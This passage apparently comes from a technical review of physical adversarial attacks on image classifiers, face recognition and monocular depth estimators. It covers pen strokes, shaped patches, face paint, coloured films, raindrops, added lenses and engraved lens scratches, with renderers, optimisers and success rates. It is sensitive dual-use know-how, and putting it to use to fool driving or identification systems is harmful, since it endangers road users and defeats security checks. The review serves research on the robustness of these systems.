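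### Drawing strokes by gradient descent

Gradient descent can also optimise shapes with crisp edges, if the renderer treats the edges properly. Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, used it to find thin black pen strokes that make an image classifier fail. Each stroke is a Bézier curve, a smooth curve whose shape depends on a few control points. With four control points P₁ to P₄, the curve is

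B(u) = (1 − u)³ P₁ + 3u(1 − u)² P₂ + 3u²(1 − u) P₃ + u³ P₄

As u goes from 0 to 1, B(u) moves from P₁ to P₄, and P₂ and P₃ control how the path curves. Each control point has two coordinates, so a drawing of three strokes has 24 free parameters. The stroke width is fixed at 1.5 pixels.

Nara and Matsui turned the curves into pixels with a differentiable rasteriser from *Differentiable Vector Graphics Rasterization for Editing and Learning* (Li, Lukáč and colleagues, 2020). A rasteriser converts shapes described by formulas into a grid of pixels. Testing only whether each pixel's centre lies inside a shape gives no gradient, as with a crisp disc. But good rasterisers use anti-aliasing, which colours each pixel according to how much of its area the shape covers.

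The area of a pixel that a shape covers changes smoothly as the shape moves. For example, suppose a crisp disc brightens a grey background from 0.5 to 0.65. A pixel 40% inside the disc has a value of 0.56. If the edge advances by a tenth of a pixel, the disc covers 50% of the pixel and the value rises to 0.575. The derivative is 0.15 per pixel of movement, which equals the difference in colour across the edge.

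Anti-aliasing software often estimates the covered area by testing sample points inside the pixel. Automatic differentiation of that program again gives zero, because each point is either inside or outside the shape. Li, Lukáč and colleagues therefore take extra samples along the edge and calculate how the pixel's colour changes as the edge moves across it. They also offer a slightly faster method that estimates the covered area from the distance to the nearest curve, but it produces some visual errors.

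These gradients come only from pixels along the edges, so they don't show whether there is a better position elsewhere in the picture. For this reason, Nara and Matsui allowed up to three random starts per photograph. An attempt could take 10,000 steps, or about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The rasteriser can become a bottleneck in bigger drawings. *Bezier Splatting for Fast and Differentiable Vector Graphics Rendering* (2025) reports that methods based on this rasteriser often need several hours to reproduce a large image with 1,024 curves.

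Each drawing only has to make the classifier give a single photograph any wrong label, which is an easier task than the camera sticker's. But Nara and Matsui wanted people to be able to copy the strokes by hand, so they averaged the loss over ten small random changes in the strokes' position, size and angle. They kept the photograph fixed because a person copying a drawing misplaces the strokes relative to the picture. Once a drawing had fooled the classifier under ten new random changes, the program added a penalty for the area covered and looked for a smaller drawing. Penalising the area from the start often prevented the attack from succeeding.

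Nara and Matsui tested two classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, each on 400 photographs that it had labelled correctly. The photographs came from Caltech-101, a collection with 101 classes. Twenty people then copied the successful drawings by hand on computers and tablets.

| Classifier | Strokes | Fooled by the computer's drawing | Also fooled by the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 (16%) | 52 (13%) |
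| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 (62%) | 208 (52%) |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53 (13%) | 35 (9%) |
| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 (43%) | 131 (33%) |

For ResNet-50 and three strokes, 84% of the successful drawings still worked after a person copied them by hand. The attack therefore doesn't depend on the exact pixels. The experiment didn't test random strokes for comparison, so it is unclear how many of these photographs the classifier would have mislabelled with three random lines drawn across them. The drawings also transferred poorly. At most 27% of the hand-drawn copies that fooled one classifier also fooled the other.

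One advantage of strokes over noise patterns is that a person can describe them. From the successful drawings, Nara and Matsui proposed rules such as "three small circles on a helicopter make ResNet-50 see an airplane". A single curve on a leopard's body led to the label "mayfly", and one line on a wrench led to "umbrella". They fooled the classifier again by drawing new strokes on other photographs according to these rules, but they give examples rather than success rates.

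A visualisation of the regions that most influenced the classifier suggested why one drawing made it label a photograph of a crab "ant". The strokes covered the part that the classifier normally relied on, and the most influential region was then a single leg that looked like an ant's. When a copied drawing failed, the most influential region had often moved somewhere else.

### Gradients through binary masks

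An opaque patch with a variable outline presents the same difficulty as a stroke. Its alpha mask is binary, with a value of 1 where the patch covers the scene and 0 elsewhere. An attack that varies a patch's shape therefore needs a substitute for the missing gradient.

One solution is to soften the edges slightly. Cheng et al. (2022), in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, did this for rectangular patches that disrupt software for estimating distances from a single picture. The mask uses the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Near an edge at row t, with the patch on the side of the smaller row numbers, the mask at row i is approximately

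m = ½ · [1 − tanh(i − t)]

This gives 0.88 one pixel inside the patch, 0.5 on the edge and 0.12 one pixel outside. The derivative with respect to t is 0.5 on the edge and 0.21 one pixel away, but less than 0.0001 five pixels away. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) added a slope to each of the four edges, turning the rectangle into an arbitrary quadrilateral.

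Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Shape Matters*, applied the same idea to polygons on photographs for image classifiers. A set of rays from a central point defines the outline, and gradient descent changes their lengths. For each pixel, the program divides its distance from the centre by the distance to the outline in the same direction. If x is this ratio, the mask is

m = ½ · [1 − tanh(100 · (x − 1))]

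The factor of 100 makes the edge very steep. For an outline 20 pixels from the centre, the mask falls from 0.88 to 0.12 within 0.4 pixels, so hardly any pixels have a useful derivative. Chen and colleagues compensate by using only the sign of each ray's gradient, so the ray moves by a fixed amount however small the gradient is. After 70% of the optimisation, the program rounds the mask to zeros and ones and then adjusts only the pattern inside.

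For circular patches, Zhao and colleagues instead kept the mask exactly binary and changed how the program computes the gradient. They first calculate a soft mask

m = max(1 − ½ · distance² / R², 0)

and then round it to 0 or 1. Since the soft value is 0.5 at a distance of R, rounding produces a crisp disc of that radius. During the gradient calculation, the program skips the rounding step and passes the gradient back to the soft mask unchanged. This is known as a straight-through estimator.

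With R = 20, for example, a pixel 10 pixels from the centre has a soft value of 0.875, which rounds to 1. The program calculates that moving the disc one pixel towards it would raise its opacity by 0.025, but the pixel is already fully covered in the actual picture. The gradient is wrong for this pixel, but it covers a wider area, including pixels up to 1.4 times R from the centre. The classifier or depth estimator always receives a patch with a sharp edge, as a printed patch would have.

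Attackers can also optimise a patch without using gradients. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) drew a smooth contour through movable points, filled it with ones and improved the shape by differential evolution, which combines and mutates a population of candidate shapes. This search needs only the detector's confidence scores. The resulting patches hid people from visible-light and infrared detectors at once, with success rates of 73% and 69% on two types of detector.

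Translucent patches avoid the problem because their opacity can take any value between 0 and 1. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024) first optimises a patch's colours at a constant opacity, then optimises the opacity of every pixel by gradient descent. The steps are separate because changes to colour and opacity can conflict when made together.

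### How much the shape matters

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of a patch's shape alone, with no adversarial pattern inside it. The table gives the share of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each classifier got wrong. The circles and squares covered about 3% of each photograph, and the optimised shapes about 2.5%.

| Classifier | Circle | Square | Optimised shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v2 | 6.8% | 4.4% | 25.8% |
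| ViT-B/16 | 2.2% | 1.6% | 20.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 23.6% |

Optimising the outline made a small patch several times more damaging, but the pattern inside matters more. When Chen and colleagues optimised both the outline and the pattern, patches covering about 2.6% of the picture fooled ResNet-152 on 97.9% of photographs.

Zhao and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from shape. They used a patch that covered 11% of the image area. The average error in a car's apparent distance was 19.18 metres when the position and outline of a rectangular patch could change, and 16.53 metres when they were fixed. Quadrilaterals and circles did about as well as rectangles at making the car seem farther away, but both did better than rectangles at making it blend into the background.

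Differential evolution produced an error of only 2.93 metres in the same study, but this is weak evidence for comparing gradient descent with search. Zhao and colleagues had optimised a pattern for the whole car before the search cut a shape out of it, so most of the pattern was missing.

A shape can also fool a classifier by resembling something. In *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025) described outlines as sums of waves and optimised them as plain shapes on a black background. With more than 20 pairs of wave coefficients, over 96% of the shapes produced the chosen ImageNet label on most of the seven classifiers tested. Simple outlines were far less effective. For "ice bear", ResNet-50's confidence rose from 1% with 5 pairs to 99% with 25.

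Wang and colleagues also used the shapes to hide parts of photographs. Covering a great white shark's teeth and dorsal fin (26% of the picture) changed the label to "hammerhead", and covering a boxer dog's face (11% of the picture) changed it to "basenji". These results are more relevant to patches on objects than to dots on a lens, because a fixed lens overlay cannot follow a fin or a face as the camera moves, and the lens would blur a detailed outline.

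### Stripes and chevrons on faces

Borsukiewicz and colleagues, whose face patterns use either free or restricted colours, rendered them as a translucent layer:

I = 0.6 · x + 0.4 · P

Here x is the photograph of a face and P is a pattern of stripes or chevrons, which a face-segmentation program confines to suitable parts of the face. The opacity was set to 0.4 because values between 0.3 and 0.5 looked realistic, and the formula was not fitted to photographs of painted skin. Gradient descent cannot make the stripes narrower than a sixteenth of the picture's width, because finer ones would be hard to paint.

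A face recognition model converts each photograph into a list of numbers and treats two photographs as showing the same person if their lists are similar enough. The loss is this similarity, averaged over many people, so one pattern has to work on all faces. Each run lasted up to 500 steps and stopped early if recognition accuracy had not fallen further for 100 steps.

The table shows how accurately four models recognised faces with the best free-colour chevrons in the digital test. IDiff-Face refers to a network trained on synthetic faces.

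| Pattern optimised on | IDiff-Face | FaceNet | IResNet50 | TransFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDiff-Face | 50.7% | 9.0% | 82.8% | 85.3% |
| FaceNet | 55.5% | 0.6% | 57.9% | 36.4% |
| IResNet50 | 68.3% | 15.2% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| TransFace | 42.3% | 2.3% | 53.0% | 46.6% |

Gradient descent clearly worked better here than choosing patterns at random. Across 100 random patterns, TransFace's accuracy on a sample of 100 people averaged 99.9% and never fell below 97%. FaceNet was much easier to disrupt, and one random pattern reduced its accuracy to 27%.

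But the search often missed the best pattern. For three of the four models, a pattern optimised on another model reduced recognition more than the one optimised on the model itself. TransFace, for instance, recognised 46.6% of faces with its own pattern and 36.4% with FaceNet's. The search on TransFace could have found the FaceNet pattern, so ten random starts were not enough, even with so few parameters.

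Borsukiewicz and colleagues then used the image generator GPT-5.2 to add six optimised and two random patterns to photographs more realistically. The best optimised pattern reduced the average accuracy of ten models to 26%, compared with 88% and 86% for the random patterns. Finally, they painted three patterns on the faces of 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs, including some without paint.

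| Painted pattern | Average of ten models | FaceNet (trained on VGGFace2) | IResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Random | 94.9% | 90.8% | 99.0% |
| Chevrons, free colours | 80.2% | 48.7% | 97.2% |
| Stripes, restricted colours | 82.8% | 62.3% | 96.7% |

The chevrons cut average accuracy to 26% in the generated pictures, but only to 80% when painted on real faces. Small painting errors are unlikely to explain this difference, since slight changes to the chevrons' colours, width and angle changed accuracy in the digital tests by less than one percentage point for most models and by about four for the most sensitive.

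Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the easy conditions of the photo session. They photographed each person on a single day, in good and consistent light, which left the models a large margin for error. The paint moved the similarity scores towards the threshold, but often not past it. Real paint may also look different from a uniform layer with an opacity of 0.4. Blending the same pattern digitally onto the volunteers' unpainted photographs would help separate these explanations.

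A smaller drop in match quality would be enough to stop a stricter system from recognising a face. Several volunteers reported that Face ID did not unlock their phones while they wore an adversarial pattern, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect this is because phones require a closer match.

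## What changes when the overlay is rain, coloured film, a lens or a scratch?

Printed dots, ovals and face paint can be rendered with one formula that blends each pixel with a colour. The same formula works for coloured films and logos, which have fewer parameters to choose. Raindrops and lenses bend light instead of blocking it, and a scratch spreads light from lamps and reflections across the picture. These overlays need other renderers, several of which have no useful gradient.

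### Coloured film

A film over the whole lens is the simplest overlay because it has no position, size or edge. In *Adversarial Color Film*, Hu and Shi (2022) describe a film by four numbers: its red, green and blue values and its "intensity", meaning opacity. They don't write out their blending function, but these four numbers are the inputs to alpha blending with a single alpha for the whole image.

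Some real films differ from alpha blending in dark areas. Under alpha blending, a blue film with an alpha of 0.4 turns a white pixel into (0.6, 0.6, 1) and a black pixel into (0, 0, 0.4). A clear filter that passes all blue light and 60% of red and green would give the same result for the white pixel, but it would leave the black pixel black because it adds no light. Alpha blending therefore describes a slightly milky film that scatters light into the camera. Hu and Shi compare the results to photographs taken in haze.

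Each film is encoded in 26 bits, with eight for each colour channel and two for one of four opacities, such as 0.3 to 0.6. A genetic algorithm searches the 67 million possible films. It starts with random films and scores each by the probability the classifier gives the correct label. In each round it replaces the tenth with the highest probabilities with new random films, recombines the bits of the others and flips some bits at random. It stops when a film produces a wrong label. The search needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights. An attacker who has the weights could use gradient descent instead.

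The attack fooled ResNet-50 on 95.9% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, but each photograph could have its own film, and any wrong label counted as a success. Hu and Shi came closer to a universal attack when they applied 27 colours at an opacity of 0.4 to 50,000 photographs. Magenta did the most damage, lowering ResNet-50's accuracy from 86% to 49%.

The success rate depends heavily on opacity. In a separate test on 1,000 photographs, it was 16% at an opacity of 0.1, 55% at 0.4 and 82% at 0.6. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 95.9% reached in the main test with opacities of 0.3 to 0.6, unless that test allowed stronger films or searched more colours.

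Some errors have a plausible explanation. For example, the classifier labelled a mud turtle "jellyfish" under a blue film, perhaps because most ImageNet photographs of jellyfish have blue backgrounds.

Hu and Shi also printed films and photographed objects through them with an iPhone. The classifier mislabelled 21 of 26 indoor photographs and 91 of 105 outdoor ones, so the attack still worked after printing and the phone's colour correction, which the renderer leaves out. But the outdoor photographs show only three kinds of object, and Hu and Shi did not compare their films with arbitrary ones. Since a single magenta film already causes so many errors in the digital test, the search may have contributed little to these results.

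### Logos

*Adv-watermark* (Jia, Wei and colleagues, 2020) uses a logo or a line of text as the overlay. The attack fixes the overlay's design and size and varies only its starting row and column and its opacity, from 0.39 to 0.78. Because the overlay is alpha-blended into an image file and never passes through a lens, it can have sharp edges and fine detail. One intended use is to protect the photographs people post, by watermarking them so that recognition software misreads them.

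The positions are whole pixels, so they have no gradient. Jia and colleagues instead search over them with a variant of basin hopping, a method that improves a solution by local search, jumps a random distance away, searches locally again and keeps the better result. Their version does this for a population of solutions and mixes the positions and opacities of old and new ones, which makes the search less likely to get stuck. For the smallest university logos, this raised the average success rate on five ImageNet classifiers from 61% to 69%.

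Those logos covered about 6% of the picture. Logos covering 44% succeeded 97% of the time, but they hid much of the scene. Jia and colleagues give no success rates for logos at random positions, so the benefit of choosing the position is unknown. As with the coloured films, each photograph could have its own settings, and any wrong label counted as a success.

### Raindrops drawn as blur

A drop of water has no colour to mix in. It bends light, so the camera records a smeared and distorted patch of the scene. Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique (2023), in *AdvRain*, imitate this by replacing every pixel inside a drop with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

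I(i, j) = sum of [ W(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b) ] / sum of W(a, b)

W(a, b) = exp(−(a² + b²) / 2σ²)

Here a and b are the row and column distances to a neighbouring pixel, and σ sets the strength of the blur. The renderer also adds a fish-eye distortion, because a drop acts as a tiny wide-angle lens. Each drop is a circle joined to an oval, and overlapping drops merge.

Suppose the scene contains fine stripes with values of 0.2 and 0.8. A grey dot with a colour of 0.5 and an opacity of 0.3 changes these to 0.29 and 0.71, so the stripes stay visible. A strong enough blur turns both values into 0.5 and removes the stripes, but the same blur leaves a blank wall unchanged.

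A blurred drop is equivalent to an opaque dot whose colour at each pixel is the local average of the scene. The renderer therefore has to blur every photograph separately, whereas with printed dots it can compute the overlay once and reuse it. The pattern can still be universal, because the drops stay in the same places in every photograph.

The number and radius of the drops are fixed, so Guesmi and colleagues choose only their positions, by random search. They first use Grad-CAM to find the regions of a picture that most influenced the classifier's answer. Then they try random positions within those regions, keep the one that lowers accuracy the most, and repeat to add further drops. Each pattern has to work on all photographs of one class.

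The table shows the accuracy that remained, with accuracy on clean photographs set to 100%.

| Drops | Radius | VGG-19, ImageNet | ResNet-34, Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 pixels | 76% | 79% |
| 10 | 15 pixels | 57% | 70% |
| 20 | 10 pixels | 59% | 69% |
| 20 | 15 pixels | 37% | 55% |

Twenty of the larger drops lower accuracy by 63 points for VGG-19 and 45 for ResNet-34, while 20 of the smaller ones lower it by 41 and 31. The drops of more than 45 and more than 40 points reported in the abstract therefore hold only for the larger size. Twenty drops with a radius of 15 pixels cover roughly a quarter of a 224-by-224 picture.

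The effect also varies between classes. With 20 of the smaller drops, VGG-19 still classified 82% of parrots correctly but only 22% of Walker hounds. ImageNet has 120 categories of dog, many of which look alike, so blurring a few details is enough to change the predicted breed.

Guesmi and colleagues compared an optimised arrangement of rain with a single random one. The optimised arrangement lowered accuracy by 60 points and the random one by 3. This suggests that position matters a lot, but one random arrangement is a weak control because others may lower accuracy much more.

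All these tests are digital. The plan was to print the drops on a translucent sticker, but ink blocks light and wouldn't blur the scene behind it. Size is also a problem, because Li, Schmidt and Kolter's printed dots had an effective radius of 40 pixels on their webcam, and making the dots smaller mostly made them fainter. Drops would probably have to sit farther from the lens, for example on a windscreen, to appear as patches of 10 or 15 pixels.

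### Real and generated raindrops

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*, sprayed real water drops on a sheet of glass, held it in front of a camera and filmed photographs on a computer screen. For each photograph, they moved and turned the glass at random for five seconds and counted the attack as a success if the classifier got at least one frame wrong. The success rate was 92% for a set of ImageNet-style photographs and 54% and 59% for two collections of traffic signs.

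This measure makes the drops look more dangerous than they are in a typical frame. Five seconds of video at 30 frames per second contain 150 frames. If each frame independently had a 1% chance of a wrong answer, 78% of photographs would count as successes. Frames in a video are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but the classifier could still be right in most frames when the reported rate is 92%. Liu and colleagues also report no comparison with dry glass, although filming a screen can cause errors by itself.

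They then trained a generative adversarial network to render raindrops digitally, instead of writing a formula for them. One neural network, the generator, adds drops to a clean photograph. It is trained to fool a second, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the results from real photographs of drops. They used 1,119 pairs of training photographs, each pair with and without real drops. A third network, a ResNet-50 classifier, steered the generator towards drops that cause errors. They trained the generator towards a classification loss of 2, which with cross-entropy means a probability of about 0.14 for the correct label.

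After training, the generator is a fixed function of the photograph and a list z of 64 numbers, which determine what the drops look like. None of these numbers stands for the position or size of a particular drop. But because the generator is a neural network, it is differentiable, and the attacker can change z in small steps that raise the target classifier's loss:

z ← z + 0.05 · sign(∂loss/∂z)

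Liu and colleagues took up to ten gradient steps from each of up to 25 random starting points, stopping at the first wrong label. This fooled six classifiers on 84% to 91% of 1,000 photographs. They also tried drawing the generator's input z at random, without gradients, and five draws were enough to fool ResNet-50 on 51% of photographs. So a good part of the success comes from the generator, which had already learned to produce misleading drops.

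The generated pictures closely resemble real ones by a standard measure, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two sets of images. The distance was 34.0 between generated and real pictures and 33.3 between two sets of real pictures. When Liu and colleagues trained the generator to aim for a higher loss, the attack became stronger but the drops looked less realistic.

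Nobody could arrange water on a window to match one of these pictures, so they are more useful for testing and training classifiers, which was also one of Liu and colleagues' aims.

### Lenses

Alpha blending computes each pixel of the result from the same pixel of the clean photograph. An added lens sends light to a different place on the sensor, so the renderer has to fetch the colour from elsewhere. For a lens that magnifies the picture by a factor m, this is

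I(u) = x(u / m)

where u is the pixel's position relative to the centre of the lens. With m = 0.8, a pixel 40 pixels from the centre shows what was previously 50 pixels away. Changing m slides the edges of the scene across the picture, so the derivative with respect to m depends on the fine detail of each photograph. Rotations and shifts of a photograph have the same property, and gradient descent does badly on them. The lens also moves the point of sharpest focus, which adds blur.

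In *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) put a small lens a few centimetres in front of a camera to mislead software that estimates distances from a single picture. A concave lens makes a car look smaller and therefore farther away, while a convex lens close to the camera makes it look larger and nearer.

For a distant object and a concave lens, their equations reduce approximately to

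apparent distance = true distance · [1 + (b − c) / |f|]

Here f is the focal length of the added lens, b is its distance from the camera lens and c is the camera's focal length. With f = −20 cm, b = 12 cm and c = 2.6 cm, a car 9 metres away should appear 13.2 metres away. In the experiment with these settings, the software estimated 13.6 metres from the iPhone pictures and 10.6 metres from those taken by a car's camera, compared with 9.9 and 8.6 metres without the added lens.

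Zhou and colleagues report average error rates of 11.48% for concave lenses and 29.84% for convex lenses in their physical tests. These rates measure how far the software's estimate was from the distance predicted by the equations, not how far the car appeared to move, so a low rate means that the attacker had good control. Even without an added lens, the estimates differed from the true distance by about 8% on average. The convex figure also excludes cases in which blur kept an object detector from finding the car.

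The equations assume that apparent size determines the estimated distance, which is only partly true. When Zhou and colleagues digitally enlarged a car to twice and three times its size, the estimate fell from 24.7 metres to 17.3 and 11.4, whereas size alone would give 12.3 and 8.2. Shrinking another car to 0.6 times its size should have raised the estimate from 14.0 to 23.3 metres, but it rose only to 14.8. The software evidently uses other cues, such as where the car meets the road.

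The optimised version of the attack varies only the focal length, which has nine possible settings, so Zhou and colleagues try them all. For each setting, the renderer rescales the area seen through the lens and blurs part of the picture by averaging the pixels in a square box, which is larger for higher settings. The loss measures how well the car's estimated distance matches the attacker's goal and how much the estimates change outside the lens. For convex lenses, the best setting changed the software's output for the car by 30% to 44%, depending on the model, compared with 12% to 23% for a random setting. The researchers tested this optimisation only digitally because they could not match the simulated blur to that of real lenses.

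They also show a simulated car crashing into a fire truck. They overwrote the distances directly in that simulation, so it illustrates the consequences of a wrong estimate but isn't evidence that a lens would cause one.

*Interpretable Adverse Lens Corruptions* (2025) studies which realistic blur, caused by imperfections in the camera's own lens, is worst for an image classifier. It describes the blur with Zernike polynomials, a standard set of shapes in optics. Each polynomial corresponds to a familiar kind of lens error, such as defocus or astigmatism, and has a coefficient that gives its strength.

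In standard optics, the coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on determine the blur in two steps. The wavefront error W, which gives how far the light waves are out of step at each point of the aperture, is a weighted sum of the polynomials Z₁, Z₂ and so on:

W = c₁Z₁ + c₂Z₂ + …

The image of a single point of light, called the point spread function, is then

PSF = | Fourier transform of [ A · exp(2πi · W) ] |²

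where A is 1 inside the aperture and 0 outside, and W is in wavelengths. To blur a photograph, the program spreads every pixel out in the shape of this function. All these steps are smooth in the coefficients, so gradient descent can raise the classifier's loss by adjusting them, and this is the method that *Interpretable Adverse Lens Corruptions* uses.

A blur found this way is easier to interpret than one given as an arbitrary grid of weights. An engineer can see whether the classifier is most sensitive to astigmatism or defocus, for example, and compare that with the errors a cheap lens is likely to have. This comparison is useful even without an attacker, because every lens has some aberrations.

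### Scratches

A scratch on a lens is almost invisible in most pictures, but it scatters some of the light from a headlight or bright reflection into a streak. The renderer for SLASH, the scratch attack by He and colleagues, therefore has to take both the scratch and the lights in the scene as inputs, though the attacker controls only the scratch.

Each scratch is a straight line, described by an angle a and an offset b from the centre of the lens or its protective cover:

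x · cos a + y · sin a = b

The renderer projects this line onto the picture. For every bright light, it finds the nearest point on the projected line and centres a streak there. Suppose the line runs horizontally along row 100 and a headlight appears in row 130, column 300. The streak then lies along row 100, centred on column 300. If the car moves so that the headlight is in column 350, the streak moves with it, whereas a dot from a sticker would stay where it was.

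The streak fades as the light moves away from the line, in proportion to

exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

where σ is a fixed number. The length of the streak follows from how far out of focus the scratch is. For the camera in the experiments, with the scratch 13 mm from the lens's optical centre, the formula gives a streak about 2 mm long on the sensor. At 20 mm it would be 35% shorter.

Because a scratch adds light, He and colleagues draw the streak by screen blending. With M as the streak's strength at a pixel, from 0 to 1, this is

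I = 1 − (1 − x) · (1 − M)

Screen blending expands to (1 − M) · x + M, which is alpha blending with a white overlay of opacity M, so only the mask, which depends on the scene's lights, is new. Screen blending only approximates adding light. If M is 0.3, a dark pixel of 0.1 becomes 0.37, close to the sum of 0.4, but a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.65, whereas true addition would give 0.8. The approximation is better at night, when most of the picture is dark.

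A path tracer, which follows simulated light rays through the scene and the lens, could model the scattering in more detail. He and colleagues decided against one because it would need the exact shape of the scratch, the lens design and how the camera's image processor works, which an attacker can rarely find out. It would also be slow, since the search has to render every candidate scratch on many frames.

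Two scratches have four free parameters. The rendered image doesn't vary smoothly with them, because the renderer draws the streaks as rectangles of pixels and cuts off values above 1, so He and colleagues use a gradient-free method called CMA-ES. In each round, CMA-ES draws 20 candidates from a normal distribution over the four parameters, scores them, then moves and reshapes the distribution to favour the best. Five rounds take 100 evaluations. Each evaluation averages the car's estimated distance over a sequence of 3 to 20 frames, because the scratches can't change between frames.

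Two other gradient-free methods found slightly stronger scratches but needed 360 and 440 evaluations. Doubling the CMA-ES budget from 100 to 200 evaluations also strengthened the attack, from 29% to 33% in one case, so the search had not fully converged at 100.

The digital tests used 892 frames from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings in which a laser scanner measured the distances. The table gives the average change in the estimated distance to a car, as a percentage of the true distance. Negative numbers mean the car appeared nearer.

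| Model | Light | Random scratches | Optimised, nearer | Optimised, farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | day | −3.0% | −20.3% | +14.3% |
| MonoDepth2 | night | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | day | −1.1% | −15.7% | +11.5% |
| md4all | night | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | day | −0.6% | −9.3% | +5.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | night | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

The largest changes, 32% nearer and 36% farther, both occurred at night, when headlights make strong streaks. They are measured from the model's estimate on the clean picture, which already contains an error. For a car 20 metres away at night, md4all's average error would put the estimate at 22.8 metres without the scratch and 16.3 metres with it.

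The random scratches are a less convincing control than they appear. Their column averages changes in both directions, so a scratch that moves a car 10% nearer would cancel out one that moves it 10% farther. The attacker also picks the best of 100 candidates, so the best of 100 random scratches would be a fairer comparison and would show how much CMA-ES adds.

A scratch has to work on cars the attacker has never seen. When He and colleagues tested scratches on new scenes with cars at similar distances and angles, the effect was typically about 60% of its original size, with a range of 24% to 92%. The attack was much weaker against object detectors that estimate a car's position in three dimensions, changing their distance estimates by at most 8.5%.

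Errors in the streak's brightness matter less than errors in its position. In one test, making the rendered streak four times as bright increased the effect only from 10% to 13%. An angle error of 5 degrees preserved at least three quarters of the effect, but the largest offset error tested reduced one shift from 14.3% to 1.2%.

For the physical test, He and colleagues engraved scratches by hand on acrylic and glass covers and mounted them in front of a camera. A second camera with a clean cover, about 3 cm away, filmed the same approaching car for comparison. The effect was strongest when the car was about 20 metres away. In the most extreme case, the software estimated its distance at about 26 metres from the scratched camera's pictures.

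At night, two cameras with clean covers already differed by 3% to 6% on average because they recorded the headlights from slightly different angles. A more informative test used the same scratched cover with the car's lights off, and the average change was only +0.1% for one model and −1.6% for another. This is good evidence that the streaks cause the errors and that the scratch has little effect without a bright light.

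A second viewpoint does not necessarily help. He and colleagues also put a scratched cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera, which calculates distance by comparing two pictures. In the area of the streak, the camera measured a distance of about 2 metres to a surface that was 21 metres away.

### Comparing the renderers

The choice of optimiser depends only partly on whether the renderer is differentiable. Hu and Shi could have used gradients for their films but wanted an attack that works without access to the model's weights. For an added lens with nine settings, a gradient would barely speed up the search. Gradients are most useful for the generated raindrops, whose 64 numbers would be hard to search one by one.

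| Overlay | Blending rule | Free parameters | Differentiable? | Optimiser | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six printed dots | alpha blending | 12 coordinates, 6 colours | yes, except the list of colours | grid search, then gradient descent | classification |
| Coloured film | alpha blending, same opacity everywhere | 4 | yes | genetic algorithm | classification |
| Logo | alpha blending | 3 | opacity only | basin hopping with a population | classification |
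| Raindrops drawn as blur | local blur and distortion | 2 per drop | no, whole-pixel positions | random search | classification |
| Generated raindrops | neural network | 64 | yes | gradient steps or random draws | classification |
| Added lens | rescaling and blur | 1, with nine settings | no | trying every setting | distance estimation |
| Lens aberrations | blur | one coefficient per aberration | yes | gradient descent | classification |
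| Two scratches | screen blending | 4 | no | CMA-ES | distance estimation, 3D detection |

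## How often does the dot attack succeed, and how far can the figures be trusted?

In 2019, Li and colleagues tested their dots on ResNet-50 digitally, by drawing them onto ImageNet photographs, and physically, by filming objects through printed stickers. The targeted fooling rate is the share of images that get the wrong label the attacker chose in advance.

| Test | Targeted fooling rate |
|---|---|
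| Digital, keyboard to mouse, six dots | 36% |
| Digital, 50 random pairs of labels, six dots | 31% |
| Digital, one pair of labels, one dot | 27.9% |
| Digital, one pair of labels, ten dots | 49.6% |
| Physical, five videos of 1,000 frames each | 42.7% to 60.5%, average about 52.5% |

The abstract of the 2019 paper gives a success rate of 49.6% for physically realizable attacks. This figure comes from the digital test with ten dots on a single pair of labels, not from the camera test. "Physically realizable" here means that the dots stay within the range that the printer and lens can produce.

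A single dot was more than half as effective as ten. The other nine added about 22 points, an average of 2.4 each, and every extra dot makes the sticker easier to notice.

The printed stickers succeeded more often than the rendered dots, although printing usually weakens an attack. The most likely reason is that the two tests used different pictures. Each video shows a particular object for a short time, while the ImageNet photographs show many different keyboards, some of them small or half hidden. Webcam pictures may also be harder for ResNet-50 to classify, so that a weaker disturbance is enough to change the label. Li and colleagues report no videos of the same scenes without a sticker, so this can't be checked.

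### Correct, chosen and other labels

Without dots, ResNet-50 labelled 85% of the keyboards correctly. With six dots, it labelled 48% correctly, 36% as "mouse" and the other 16% as something else.

These three shares together are much more informative than the drop in accuracy alone. The classifier got 15% of the clean photographs wrong, so it can have labelled at most 15% of them "mouse". The dots raised that share to 36%, an increase of between 21 and 36 percentage points. Dots that only hid parts of the keyboard would have spread the errors over many labels, such as "typewriter keyboard" or "notebook computer".

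"Mouse" is a fairly easy target because keyboards and mice often appear in the same photograph. The test on 50 random pairs of labels is better evidence that the dots can steer the classifier. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so most random pairs are unrelated, and a clean photograph would almost never get the chosen label by accident. The dots must therefore account for nearly all of the 31%.

In the five videos, ResNet-50 gave the correct label in about 27% of frames on average, the attacker's chosen label in 52.5% and some other label in the remaining fifth. Counting every wrong label as a success would raise the attack's success rate from 52.5% to about 73%.

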